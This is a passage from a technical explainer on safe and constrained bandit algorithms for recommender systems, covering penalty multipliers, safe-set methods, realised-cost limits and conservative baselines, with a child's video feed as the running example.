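The method follows its formula and keeps showing the clip about once every 33 rounds. After 1,000 rounds the child has seen it 36 times, or in 3.6% of rounds, and that average is falling toward the permitted 3%.

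A larger step shortens the initial run of showings. With η = 1, the clip appears once instead of seven times before the penalty is high enough to stop it, but it still returns about every 33 rounds in the long run. With η back at 0.1, setting τ to 0 keeps the penalty from falling, so the clip disappears permanently after six or seven showings. That works only with exact labels. If a classifier's risk scores replace the labels and even the cartoon scores 0.02, the penalty rises every round until the learner's choices depend almost entirely on risk.

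These methods need a harm score for every item shown, which a recommender would normally have to take from a label or classifier. If the classifier scores the horror clip as harmless, the penalty never rises and the recommender keeps showing the clip.

Larger systems have a less regular version of the cycle in the table. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated total of past errors. They damped the swings by adding a term for the size of the current error and one for how fast the cost is changing, as an industrial controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that both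 earlier updates are special cases of its own. Its tests were in simulation. A better controller shortens the initial run of horror clips and steadies the rate afterwards, but it still holds the system to an average of 3%.

### When safe rounds pay for unsafe ones

The horror clip returns because each cartoon slightly lowers the penalty for violations, until it is too low to stop the learner from showing the clip again. Yuan and Lamperski described this cancellation in limits on a running total. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain how it undermines the guarantees for such methods. A learner that alternates between too safe and unsafe episodes, by equal amounts, can have zero total violation and zero regret while being unsafe half the time. They give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall, where driving extra carefully on the next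 trip doesn't undo the crash.

A better proof alone cannot fix the guarantees, because the multiplier makes the system swing back and forth. Its average over many episodes settles down, but the policy running on a given day may not. Müller and colleagues changed the method to shrink the multiplier slightly at every step and to reward the policy for keeping some randomness. They proved that, with these changes, the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes even when only the unsafe episodes count. The proof covers only problems small enough for the learner to treat every situation separately, which rules out most recommenders.

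Under some limits, overuse at one time can be offset by underuse at another. An advertiser who spends too much on Monday can spend less on Tuesday and still stay within the week's budget. Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, use a multiplier to control a learner's total consumption of resources, and let some actions replenish what others use up. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, extend this kind of guarantee to contexts that change unpredictably, such as users whose tastes vary over the day. They compare the learner with a policy that meets the limit in every round, but require the learner to meet it only over the long run.

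Cancellation can also happen between users. If one multiplier serves the whole platform, every cartoon an adult watches lowers the penalty for showing a child the horror clip. A remedy is to give each situation its own multiplier, so that the penalty for showing a 13-year-old a clip depends only on what 13-year-olds see. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to predict these separate multipliers. According to the paper, such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier, partly because they can also raise the penalty for safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. In a recommender, a harmless ghost story might receive as large a penalty as the horror clip it resembles.

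A related failure occurs when harm shows up late. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes recommenders that penalise a type of content after signs of harm, let the penalty fade, and then promote the same content again when similar circumstances return. It proposes that the platform keep a lasting record of where harm has occurred and restrict the routes back to it. For a child's feed, the simplest such record is a mask made from a list of blocked items.

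### Constrained SquareCB

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, address cancellation directly for contextual bandits. They start from SquareCB, an existing method that predicts a score for each action and then chooses at random, favouring high scores. If there are K actions, every action except the best one gets the probability

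p(a) = 1 / (K + γ · gap(a))

where gap(a) is how far the action's score falls below the best score, and γ sets how strongly the learner favours the best. The best action gets the remaining probability.

The new method includes a penalty μ in the scores, but works it out afresh in every round instead of carrying it over:

1. It estimates the expected cost of its choice with no penalty. If this is within the limit b, it sets μ to 0.
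2. Otherwise it searches for the smallest μ that brings the estimated cost down to b.
3. If no penalty up to a fixed maximum is enough, it uses the maximum.

Sometimes a tiny change in μ makes the estimated cost jump from above b to below it. The learner then mixes the sets of probabilities from either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals b.

Showing cartoons in earlier rounds does not reduce the penalty under this scheme, because the penalty depends only on the current estimates. The measure of violation adds up only the amounts by which the expected cost exceeds b, so rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it. Pandit and colleagues prove that this total grows roughly in proportion to √T if the prediction errors stay small, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. One version of the method applies the limit to the average over all contexts, so safe recommendations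 to adults could still offset unsafe ones to a child. A recommender with young users would need the other version, which applies the limit in each context separately.

In the running example, with the three labelled videos, b = 0.03, γ = 100 and accurate estimates, the search gives μ ≈ 0.90. The horror clip then has a 3% chance of appearing in each round, the football clip 12.5% and the cartoon the rest. The child no longer sees the horror clip seven times in a row at the start, but because its chance stays at 3% in every round, about 95% of 100-video sessions would include it at least once.

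Lowering b reduces that figure but cannot bring it to zero, because the formula for p(a) gives every action some probability, however heavy its penalty. The theory also assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin δ. No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so b has to be positive. The bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it weakens as the limit gets stricter. The method prevents rounds below the limit from offsetting rounds above it, but it still limits only expected cost.

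The experiments compared the method with an ordinary multiplier and with Sarkar and Sinha's approach on two simulated control problems. In the drone problem, the learner chose among six controllers and had to keep the average overshoot above the target height within 1.75 cm. In the building problem, it chose among eight thermostat schedules. Total violation was six to nine times lower than with the older methods. On the drone problem, the new method settled within 1,000 episodes, while the older ones took about 10,000 and accumulated more than half of their total violation in that time.

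A further test on the building used a maximum penalty of 0.1, which was too low because the problem needed about 0.31. Discomfort stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run. The same would happen in the feed with any maximum below 0.60, because the learner would keep showing the horror clip despite the penalty.

Nobody has yet reported a test of constrained SquareCB on a recommender. The algorithm would need a score for how unsuitable each shown item is, which again means relying on a classifier. It would also need at least one permitted option in every context, which a "show nothing" action would provide.

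### When a soft limit is the right choice

Soft limits work well when a better result in one round makes up for a worse one in another, as with video quality. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates personalised video advertisements at Kuaishou, a platform with more than 400 million daily users. Training maximises a reward based on user feedback and uses multipliers to hold video quality and the match to the user's interests to set standards. The multipliers use the controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed. In live tests, the system raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87%. A slightly blurred advertisement does no lasting harm, so banning every video that fell just below a fixed standard would be wasteful.

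The same reasoning applies to some limits for teenagers. One mildly sad video is no problem, and a penalty that grows with the number of sad videos recently shown would make another less likely without excluding one the teenager particularly wants. The platform can set this penalty too low at first and correct it later, because each mistake does little harm. It cannot do this with pornography, because showing it even once is the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

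Supporters of soft limits can argue that a mask is too crude for uncertain cases. With a cut-off of 0.10, it blocks a video with a risk score of 0.101 and passes one with 0.099, although the classifier can barely distinguish them. It also blocks a valuable video about recovering from an eating disorder if a worthless one with the same risk score would be blocked. A weighted score gives similar results for videos with similar risk and value and can, in principle, let a valuable enough video through despite its risk.

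The weakness of this argument is that recommenders usually measure value by engagement. Suppose the recovery video has a watch rate of 0.20 and a permissibility of 0.60. At σ = 0.6 it scores 0.36, while the cartoon scores 0.54 and the horror clip 0.58. The recommender would therefore show the horror clip, the unsuitable video that is hardest to stop watching. Unless the reward measures benefit to the viewer, a soft limit lets through the wrong videos. Having people review borderline cases is a better way to let the useful ones through.

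Hard and soft limits are easy to combine. A platform can first mask everything a child must never see, then use penalties to rank what remains by how repetitive, upsetting or poorly made it is. The mask's guarantee still holds, and the penalties are used only for decisions where a mistake is tolerable.

Soft limits also suit adults who want to restrain their own habits, such as by watching fewer videos late at night, because adults are entitled to change their minds. Mattei told VentureBeat that people who can set such a limit for themselves can also override it. VentureBeat mentions one remedy, which is to let a friend or family member control the setting.

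## Learning an unknown limit without crossing it

A penalty on unsafe items rises only after the learner has shown some, and a mask works only if somebody has already decided which items are permitted. Safe bandit algorithms instead start from an action that their designers know to be safe, and use the data they collect from it to work out which other actions are safe before trying them.

### Widening the safe set

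Most of these algorithms describe each item by a list of features, x. They assume that its expected reward, θ·x, and its expected cost, μ·x, are weighted totals of those features. The learner knows neither set of weights. If τ is the highest permitted cost, each round runs as follows:

1. The learner estimates both sets of weights from past rounds and works out how far wrong each estimate could be for each item. This margin is narrow for items that resemble those it has often shown, and wide for unfamiliar ones.
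2. It forms the safe set, which contains every item whose estimated cost plus margin is at most τ.
3. From the safe set, it shows the item with the highest estimated reward plus margin.
4. It observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and updates its estimates.

The learner is therefore pessimistic about an item's safety and optimistic about its reward. Uncertainty keeps an item out of the safe set in step 2, even though it makes the item more attractive in step 3.

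Suppose a classifier scores the videos in the 13-year-old's feed for how frightening they are. The cartoon scores 0.1, the football clip 0.2, the unlabelled upload 0.4 and the horror clip 0.9. A video's expected harm is μ times its score, and the learner gets a noisy reading of the harm after each video. The limit is 0.25. The true value of μ is 0.5, but at the start the designers know only that it is at most 2.

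| What the learner knows about μ | Highest score it can permit | Safe set |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 0.125 | Cartoon |
| At most 1 | 0.25 | Cartoon, football clip |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.42 | Cartoon, football clip, new upload |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | Cartoon, football clip, new upload |

By the third row, even the lowest plausible value of μ gives the horror clip a cost of 0.36, so the learner can classify it as unsafe using data from milder videos, without showing the clip to anybody.

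This inference depends on harm rising in proportion to the score. If nothing scoring below 0.3 frightened a 13-year-old, the cartoon and the football clip would produce readings near zero. The highest plausible value of μ would then fall below 0.28, and the horror clip would enter the safe set. The learner would show the horror clip despite having followed every step correctly.

### Safe-LUCB and its successors

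Earlier safe-set methods were proven to converge on a good action, but had no regret bounds. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) bounded the regret of an algorithm called Safe-LUCB. They assume that the action set is convex, so any blend of two available actions is also available, and that the "zero" action lies inside it. They also assume that the unknown weights have a length of at most S and that the noise is sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a bell curve.

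For a set number of rounds, Safe-LUCB picks at random among the actions that would meet the limit under every possible set of weights of length S or less. It then switches to the loop described above. It starts with random picks because the safe action with the best reward may reveal little about where the limit lies. In one of the paper's simulations, leaving out the random phase made regret much worse.

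The right length for the random phase depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the limit and the cost of the best safe action. In the example, the best safe action is the new upload, with an expected cost of 0.20, so the gap is 0.05. The number of random rounds needed grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many rounds.

If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the gap is zero or unknown, the proven bound grows as T^(2/3), and the random phase alone lasts on the order of T^(2/3) rounds. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Amani and colleagues also describe a variant that estimates the gap as it runs and stops the random phase early, but they don't prove a separate regret bound for it.

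Safe-LUCB infers the cost from observed rewards, assuming that the weights that determine the reward also determine the cost through a conversion the designers already know. A recommender built this way would have to infer harm from what people watch, which is a problem when the unsuitable horror clip is also the most watchable video in the feed.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, wrote the limit as a floor under the expected reward of every action. The learner starts with a baseline action whose reward, b₀, is above the floor, b. Their algorithm, SEGE, spends this slack on exploration by blending a safe action with a random one:

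exploratory action = (1 − ρ) · (safe action) + ρ · (random action), with ρ below (b₀ − b)/(2Sr)

where r is the greatest distance from the centre of the action set to its edge. As data arrive, SEGE replaces the baseline in the blend with better actions that it has found to be safe. It plays its best guess unblended once even a pessimistic estimate of that action's reward clears the floor and it has collected enough data in every direction. Its regret grows no faster than √T · log T.

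In the simulation, the baseline earned a reward of 2.24, the floor was 1.79, and random exploration made up 22.4% of each blend. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs. An older algorithm that constrains only the running total of reward fell below the floor early on, although its regret grew more slowly at first.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) presents a version of Thompson sampling that relies less on the baseline. It falls back on a blend of the baseline and a random action when the safe set is empty or there is too little data. The paper proves that the number of fallbacks over T rounds is proportional to log T, compared with √T for SEGE. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, but these figures omit constant factors, which can be large. For example, halving the permitted shortfall below the baseline multiplies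 the paper's bound by about 16.

Moradipari and colleagues also cover the case closest to a child's feed, where the limit applies to a separate quantity with its own unknown weights. The learner must observe that quantity after each action. In their recommender example, the learner avoids items that users extremely dislike, which would not protect a 13-year-old who likes the horror clip. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the same safe set and fallback to a network of learners.

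### Videos do not come in small doses

Blending makes sense for medicines because a doctor can add a little of a new drug to an established treatment. Khezeli and Bitar use clinical trials as their main example. A recommender can't blend a single video this way, since even ten seconds of a horror clip may include its worst moment. It can show the clip at random on 3% of rounds, which keeps average exposure low, but each child who is shown the clip still gets the full exposure.

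Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a safe starting action is "absolutely necessary" for the limit to hold from the first round. Their algorithm for limits that hold with high probability is practical only if the learner can also blend the safe action with each of the others in any proportion. When the actions are separate items that can't be blended, their practical algorithm limits only the expected cost.

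Shared features can partly replace blends, as the fright scores did in the example. Without shared features, the learner can't use evidence about the cartoon to estimate the unlabelled upload's cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Because the highest plausible cost is 1, which is above any useful limit, the learner never shows the upload or learns its cost, and the safe set stays as it was on the first day.

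Strict limits also make learning slow. The regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of the safe action and d is the number of features. Take the cartoon as the safe action, with a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0. If τ is 0.25, the factor in front of d√T is 3.8. If τ is 0.01, it is 71, and the learner needs about 350 times as many rounds to bring the bound on average regret down to the same level.

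At τ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so this method, like constrained SquareCB, cannot express a rule that something must never appear.

### Limiting the cost that occurs

All the methods so far limit an expected value, which gives little protection when an action's results vary a lot. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that occurs. They require that

P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in every round

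where C is the realised cost and δ is the chance of failure that the designer will accept.

Their learner observes a context X and chooses a dose α between 0 and 1. The reward and the cost are then

R = g(α) · (θ·X + noise) and C = g(α) · (μ·X + noise)

The designer knows the function g, which rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at a full dose. Because g multiplies both the average and the noise, a larger dose makes the outcome more harmful on average and less predictable.

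Their Lemma 1 gives a sufficient condition for safety. If m = μ·X is the expected cost of a full dose and κ measures the spread of the cost noise, a dose meets the requirement whenever

g(α) · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

The condition follows from a tail bound on the noise. The cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds τ/g(α) − m. For sub-Gaussian noise, the chance of reaching a level e is at most exp(−e²/2κ²), which equals δ when e = κ√(2 ln(1/δ)). The dose is safe if τ/g(α) − m is at least that large, and rearranging gives the condition. Because the condition covers every noise distribution with tails this thin, it is usually stricter than necessary for any particular one.

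The algorithm built on the lemma works as follows:

1. In the first round, it uses the largest dose that would be safe under the worst weights the designer considers possible. It needs no example of a safe action, because a dose of zero costs nothing.
2. After each round with a positive dose, it divides the observed reward and cost by g(α) and updates its estimates of θ and μ. Rounds with a dose of zero carry no information.
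3. For the next context, it puts the highest plausible value of m into the condition from Lemma 1 and finds the largest dose that satisfies it.
4. It gives that dose if the highest plausible reward is positive, and otherwise gives nothing.

If S bounds the length of the weights and L the length of the contexts, the regret bound is of order

(1 + SL/τ) · β · √(dT ln(1 + TL²/d))

where β, the width of the confidence sets, grows roughly as √(d ln T). Apart from logarithms, the whole expression grows as d√T, and no algorithm can do better in its dependence on d and T for linear problems. Dragazis and Pacchiano note that δ does not appear in the bound. The benchmark is a policy that knows the true weights but must meet the same limit, so a stricter δ lowers the reward of both. They also prove a version for reward and cost functions that are not linear.

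In simulations with 5 or 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the researchers compared their algorithm with one that limits only expected cost. Across cost limits from 0.1 to 1.0, the new algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. The comparison algorithm exceeded it in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest limit and 13.2% at the highest. A large gap is expected because, when a learner holds its expected cost exactly at the limit, its actual cost will exceed the limit about half the time if the noise is symmetric. The researchers acknowledge that the two algorithms have different goals.

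Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA records of ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose, change in voltage as the reward and temperature as the cost. A language model turned each recent stretch of operation into 2,048 numbers. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated the fitted weights as the truth when testing on the rest. The linear assumption therefore held by construction, so the test gives no evidence of how the algorithm behaves when harm is not linear. They did not test the algorithm on a recommender.

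### A borderline topic as a dose

A recommender can choose what share of a feed to give to a topic, though it cannot divide a single video into doses. Suppose each round is one evening's feed and α is the share given to melancholy videos. The cost is a score from a short questionnaire that measures how low a teenager feels afterwards. Assume that g(α) = α, the threshold is 0.2, and a feed of only melancholy videos has an estimated mean cost of 0.2.

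If the uncertainty margin on that estimate is 0.3, the mean cost could be as high as 0.5, so the largest safe share is 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. Once more data have cut the margin to 0.05, the largest safe share rises to 0.2/0.25 = 0.80.

These figures limit only the average evening. To limit the cost on each evening, the learner adds the noise term from Lemma 1. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.1 × √(2 ln 20), or about 0.245, and the permitted shares fall:

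| What the learner knows | Largest share, limiting the mean cost | Largest share, limiting the cost that occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No data, but the mean is at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Margin of 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The mean exactly | 1.00 | 0.45 |

More data can remove the uncertainty about the mean but not the variation from one evening to the next, so the share in the last column never rises above 0.45. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questionnaires, so cutting it from 0.3 to 0.05 takes about 36 times as many.

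Exposure caps probably suit the method better than any other limit on a child's feed. But the algorithm gives the largest dose it estimates to be safe whenever the reward looks positive. If the reward is viewing time and the teenager tends to watch melancholy videos, the algorithm will raise the share of those videos to the limit every evening. A doctor has a reason to raise a dose because the drug treats an illness. A platform would need a comparable benefit to the teenager to justify exposing them to as much harm as the limit allows.

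### One round or a whole run

A guarantee of "99% safe" can mean that each item has at most a 1% chance of breaking the limit. A child who sees 200 videos a day could then see an average of two forbidden ones a day. If failures are independent, the child could have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one on a given day. Across a million such children, the guarantee allows an average of two million violations a day. The 0.02% rate from the simulations would still produce about 40,000 a day.

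A whole-run guarantee means instead that, with 99% probability, no violation occurs in any round. Amani and colleagues derive one from the fact that, with probability 1 − δ, the true weights lie inside the confidence set in every round. While they do, every action the algorithm chooses has an expected cost within the limit. Noise can still push the realised cost over the limit in a given round.

Khezeli and Bitar let the designer set a separate failure chance, δₜ, for each round. If these chances add up to a small total, the guarantee covers the whole run, because the chance of any failure is never more than their sum. In their simulation they use

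δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²), with δ = 0.1

This allows about a 6% chance of failure in the first round and 0.0006% in the hundredth, and the total never exceeds 10%. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the designer can divide the total among them, much as Moradipari and colleagues do.

Some methods limit the rate of violations but don't rule them out. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) let the user set the share of rounds that may break the limit, such as 1% in a clinical trial. Their method becomes more cautious when the running rate gets too high. They stress that controlling this rate is not enough by itself for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

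| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Expected cost | The whole run, with failure chance δ |
| Khezeli and Bitar | Expected reward | Each round, or the whole run if the chances δₜ have a small total |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | Realised cost | Each round, with chance δ of failure from noise, plus a separate chance δ′ that the estimates are wrong |
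| Avery and colleagues | Shortfall against a baseline | A maximum share of rounds |

Extending a per-round guarantee to the whole run seems to reduce the permitted share surprisingly little. In the melancholy example, with a margin of 0.05, a 5% chance of failure each evening permits a share of 0.40, but also an average of up to ten bad evenings in 200. Spreading a 5% chance over all 200 evenings gives each a δ of 0.00025 and lowers the share only to 0.30. Covering a million teenagers for a year, with a 1% chance of any violation among them, still permits a share of 0.21.

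This result is a reason to doubt the noise assumption. The last calculation assumes that the noise's tails stay as thin as a bell curve's out to about seven times κ, which no feasible amount of data could confirm. A few teenagers who react far more strongly than the model allows would make the guarantee false.

A whole-run guarantee can also fail for every child at once. If one model serves a million children, a 1% failure chance means a 1% chance that the confidence set is wrong for all of them. If each child has a separate model, about 10,000 children could have a faulty one. In both cases, the theorem doesn't limit how many unsuitable videos the affected children see, so a platform with a shared model needs a way to detect the failure and stop the learner.

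### Declining to choose

A learner that can't tell whether an action is safe can also choose to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a central point where committing is beneficial, and assume that rewards change gradually with distance.

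Caution is provably necessary, but it can't solve every case. If situations can be extremely unfamiliar, any algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the learner has no safe way to find out whether committing is harmless.

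Their algorithm sets a trusted region around the central point and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is ln T, which grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand rounds to 14 for a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show with confidence that the average reward there is negative. After that, it always abstains in that cell.

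For n features, the regret bound grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), times logarithmic factors, plus a term for situations outside the region. The exponent rises from 0.75 with two features to 0.92 with ten, so average regret falls very slowly with ten features. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge both this weakness and the need to know in advance how quickly rewards can change.

For a child's feed, it is sensible to abstain outside the region. When a new upload is unlike anything reviewers have cleared, the app shows a reviewed video instead, so abstaining has little downside. De Toni and colleagues address the related problem of lists that become too short after filtering. They refill these lists using signals from items people have already consumed.

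Inside the trusted region, though, the learner reverses the default of a safe set and keeps committing until it has proof of harm. It would therefore go on showing children a type of upload until enough showings had gone badly. The method allows such mistakes on the assumption that inputs close to familiar ones can do only limited damage. That assumption fails for disturbing videos disguised as children's programmes, which would fall well inside the region.

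### When nobody observes the harm

Research on exploration in recommenders has paid little attention to these methods. According to *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), earlier work on discovering users' new interests by showing them unfamiliar items did not consider safety. Like the self-adjusting penalties, most safe bandit algorithms need a safety measurement after each action. A thermometer can provide this for a battery, but a video app has no comparable way to measure how a video affects a child.

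Complaints are a poor substitute. Suppose 10% of the videos from some source are unsuitable, but only one child in 100 reports an unsuitable video. The learner sees complaints on 0.1% of showings. If the limit is 1%, the source looks ten times safer than required and enters the safe set. More data makes this worse, because the margin shrinks around the wrong number. Questionnaires are better for gradual effects such as low mood, but the answers arrive late and many children will not give any.

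Avery and colleagues deal with one kind of missing measurement. Their limit compares a new action with what the usual policy would have achieved, which nobody observes because the usual policy was not applied. They estimate a cautious upper bound on that outcome from past data. To allow for errors in the bound, they reduce the violation rate that the algorithm aims for from α to

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

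where ε is the chance that the bound is too low. With α at 5% and ε at 1%, the target becomes about 4%. With four such estimates it would be only about 1%, and the method would often fall back on the usual policy.

The method was tested on film ratings from MovieLens. The learner tried to recommend less popular films without letting ratings fall much below those for a policy that picked from the five most popular. It broke this limit less often than permitted, while an optimiser with no safety limit broke it far more often than permitted. The test used only five users, chosen because their ratings for the relevant films were already on record. The method also needs to observe the outcome of the new action, but in a child's feed nobody measures the harm from either the new video or the one it replaces.

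For a forbidden category, limiting the realised cost also adds little to what a mask already does. If a video's cost is 1 when it is unsuitable and 0 otherwise, keeping the cost under a threshold such as 0.2 with probability 1 − δ means that the chance of unsuitability is at most δ. A mask already sets this limit by applying a cut-off to a risk score. Dragazis and Pacchiano's result is useful mainly when harm varies in degree.

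The pessimistic half of the method is still useful for a mask. Most filters compare a classifier's central estimate with the cut-off. A more careful filter would add the margin first, so an upload with an estimated risk of 0.08 and a margin of 0.05 would fail a cut-off of 0.10. Videos in less widely spoken languages would usually have wider margins because the classifier has seen fewer examples, so more of them would wait for review. This would disadvantage viewers and creators in those languages, and the remedy is to label more examples.

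Human reviewers can supply the missing safety measurements, so the safe set can grow without testing anything on children. If reviewers check a random sample of a channel's videos and find none unsuitable, they can be 95% confident that the unsuitable share is at most about 3 divided by the number checked. They would need to clear about 300 videos to admit a channel under a 1% limit, and about 3,000 under a 0.1% limit. Reviewers could start with the channels whose approval would make the most content available, much as safe Bayesian optimisation tests actions that could enlarge its safe set.

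Few small channels have 300 videos, so most would need each upload reviewed. Approved channels also need continued sampling, because a clean record is a poor guide to future videos if the owner sells the channel or starts making a different kind of video.

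## Guarantees that a new policy does no worse than the old one

Most platforms that test a new recommender already have one that works reasonably well, and the performance of this baseline policy can serve as the minimum for the new one. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) state the underlying assumption that a platform can always run the baseline without risk. That is reasonable when the risk is lost revenue, but much less so if the baseline already shows some children unsuitable videos.

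### Saving up before exploring

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can never afford to lose more than 10% of its website's revenue. An ordinary bandit algorithm might lose more than that in its first few days. Their rule requires that, after every round t,

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where μ(a) is the expected reward of item a, μ₀ is the expected reward of the baseline's item, and α is the share of reward that the company can afford to lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

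1. It picks the item with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB does.
2. It works out what the budget would be after showing that item, using the lowest plausible reward for every item whose value is uncertain.
3. If the result is zero or more, it shows the item. Otherwise it shows the baseline's item.

Suppose the old policy for the 13-year-old always shows the cartoon, whose watch rate is known to be 0.30, and α is 0.2. The floor is then 0.24 per round. Each showing of the cartoon adds 0.06 to the budget, and showing an untried item could use up 0.24, because its watch rate might be zero.

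| Round | Budget before | Worst case after an untried item | What the child sees | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.24 | Cartoon | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.18 | Cartoon | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.12 | Cartoon | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.06 | Cartoon | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0 | Untried item | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.24 | Cartoon | 0.06 |

At first, the learner must show (1 − α)/α cartoons for each trial, which is four at a tolerance of 20% and 19 at a tolerance of 5%. The wait gets shorter as evidence comes in. If the lower bound on the new upload's watch rate reaches 0.25 after 500 trials, the algorithm counts each of them as 0.25 instead of 0, which adds 125 to the budget. From then on it can show the upload freely, because 0.25 is above the floor.

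The untried item in round 5 could also be the horror clip. Once the learner has determined that the clip's watch rate is 0.90, each showing adds 0.66 to the budget, 11 times as much as a cartoon, so showing the forbidden clip becomes the best way to increase the budget for further exploration.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a simpler plan, which shows only the baseline until the savings can cover any later loss and then explores freely. That multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or about 17 in this example. Conservative UCB's regret over n rounds with K alternatives grows as

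√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the price of caution. They prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of about this size in the worst case.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to contexts, so that the baseline can choose differently for different users. It also covers the case where the baseline's reward is uncertain. That uncertainty can make a learner far too cautious, as Cheng (2026) explains in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. Suppose a new video is identical to the baseline's choice, their shared watch rate is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and α is 0.05. Comparing the new video's worst case with the baseline's best case gives 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.18, so the learner rejects the new video even though it is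 as good as the baseline's. Cheng's method bounds the difference between the two directly, so the uncertainty they share largely cancels out.

In one of Cheng's simulations, a learner that bounded the two rewards separately fell back on the old policy in 88% of rounds. Bounding the difference between them instead cut this to 19%, and also re-evaluating earlier rounds as data arrived cut it to 0.5%. When the past data came only from the baseline action, the figures were 94%, 92% and 12%. A platform whose old recommender never explored is closer to this second case.

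A floor can also let unsuitable items through. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that show two items and record which one the user prefers. When such a learner runs out of budget, it shows the baseline item beside an informative partner, because showing the baseline twice would teach it nothing. The paper's limit scores each pair by its better item, so any pair containing the baseline passes. The two-item design makes sense for comparing search results, but in a child's feed the limit would allow a horror clip shown beside a baseline cartoon.

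### Estimating a policy before anyone sees it

Conservative bandits learn about a new item by showing it. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how a new policy would perform from a log of the old policy's choices. The usual method gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often. If the old policy π₀ chose item aᵢ in context xᵢ and earned reward rᵢ, the estimate for a new policy π is

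R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Suppose the old policy showed the cartoon 800 times and the football clip 200 times, and the user watched the cartoon 240 times and the football clip 50 times. The new policy would show each half the time. Each showing of the cartoon gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each showing of the football clip gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new policy's estimated watch rate is (240 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5)/1,000 = 0.275, compared with 0.29 for the old policy.

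The log might be unrepresentative by chance, so a cautious platform subtracts a margin. The version that Jagerman and colleagues use is equivalent to

margin = √(2 ln(2/δ) · V/(n − 1)) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted rewards, b is the largest value a weighted reward can take, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 0.05, the margin in the example is 0.071, which gives a lower bound of 0.204. With 100,000 logged rounds, the lower bound would be about 0.270. Large weights increase both terms, so the method needs far more data when the new policy favours items that the old one rarely showed.

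The Safe Exploration Algorithm trains a new policy in the background while the old one serves users. It switches only when the lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper bound on the old policy's. The new policy then collects data on choices that the old one seldom made. At each check, the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% with the published setting of δ = 0.05. Because this limit applies to each check separately, frequent checks raise the chance of at least one bad switch.

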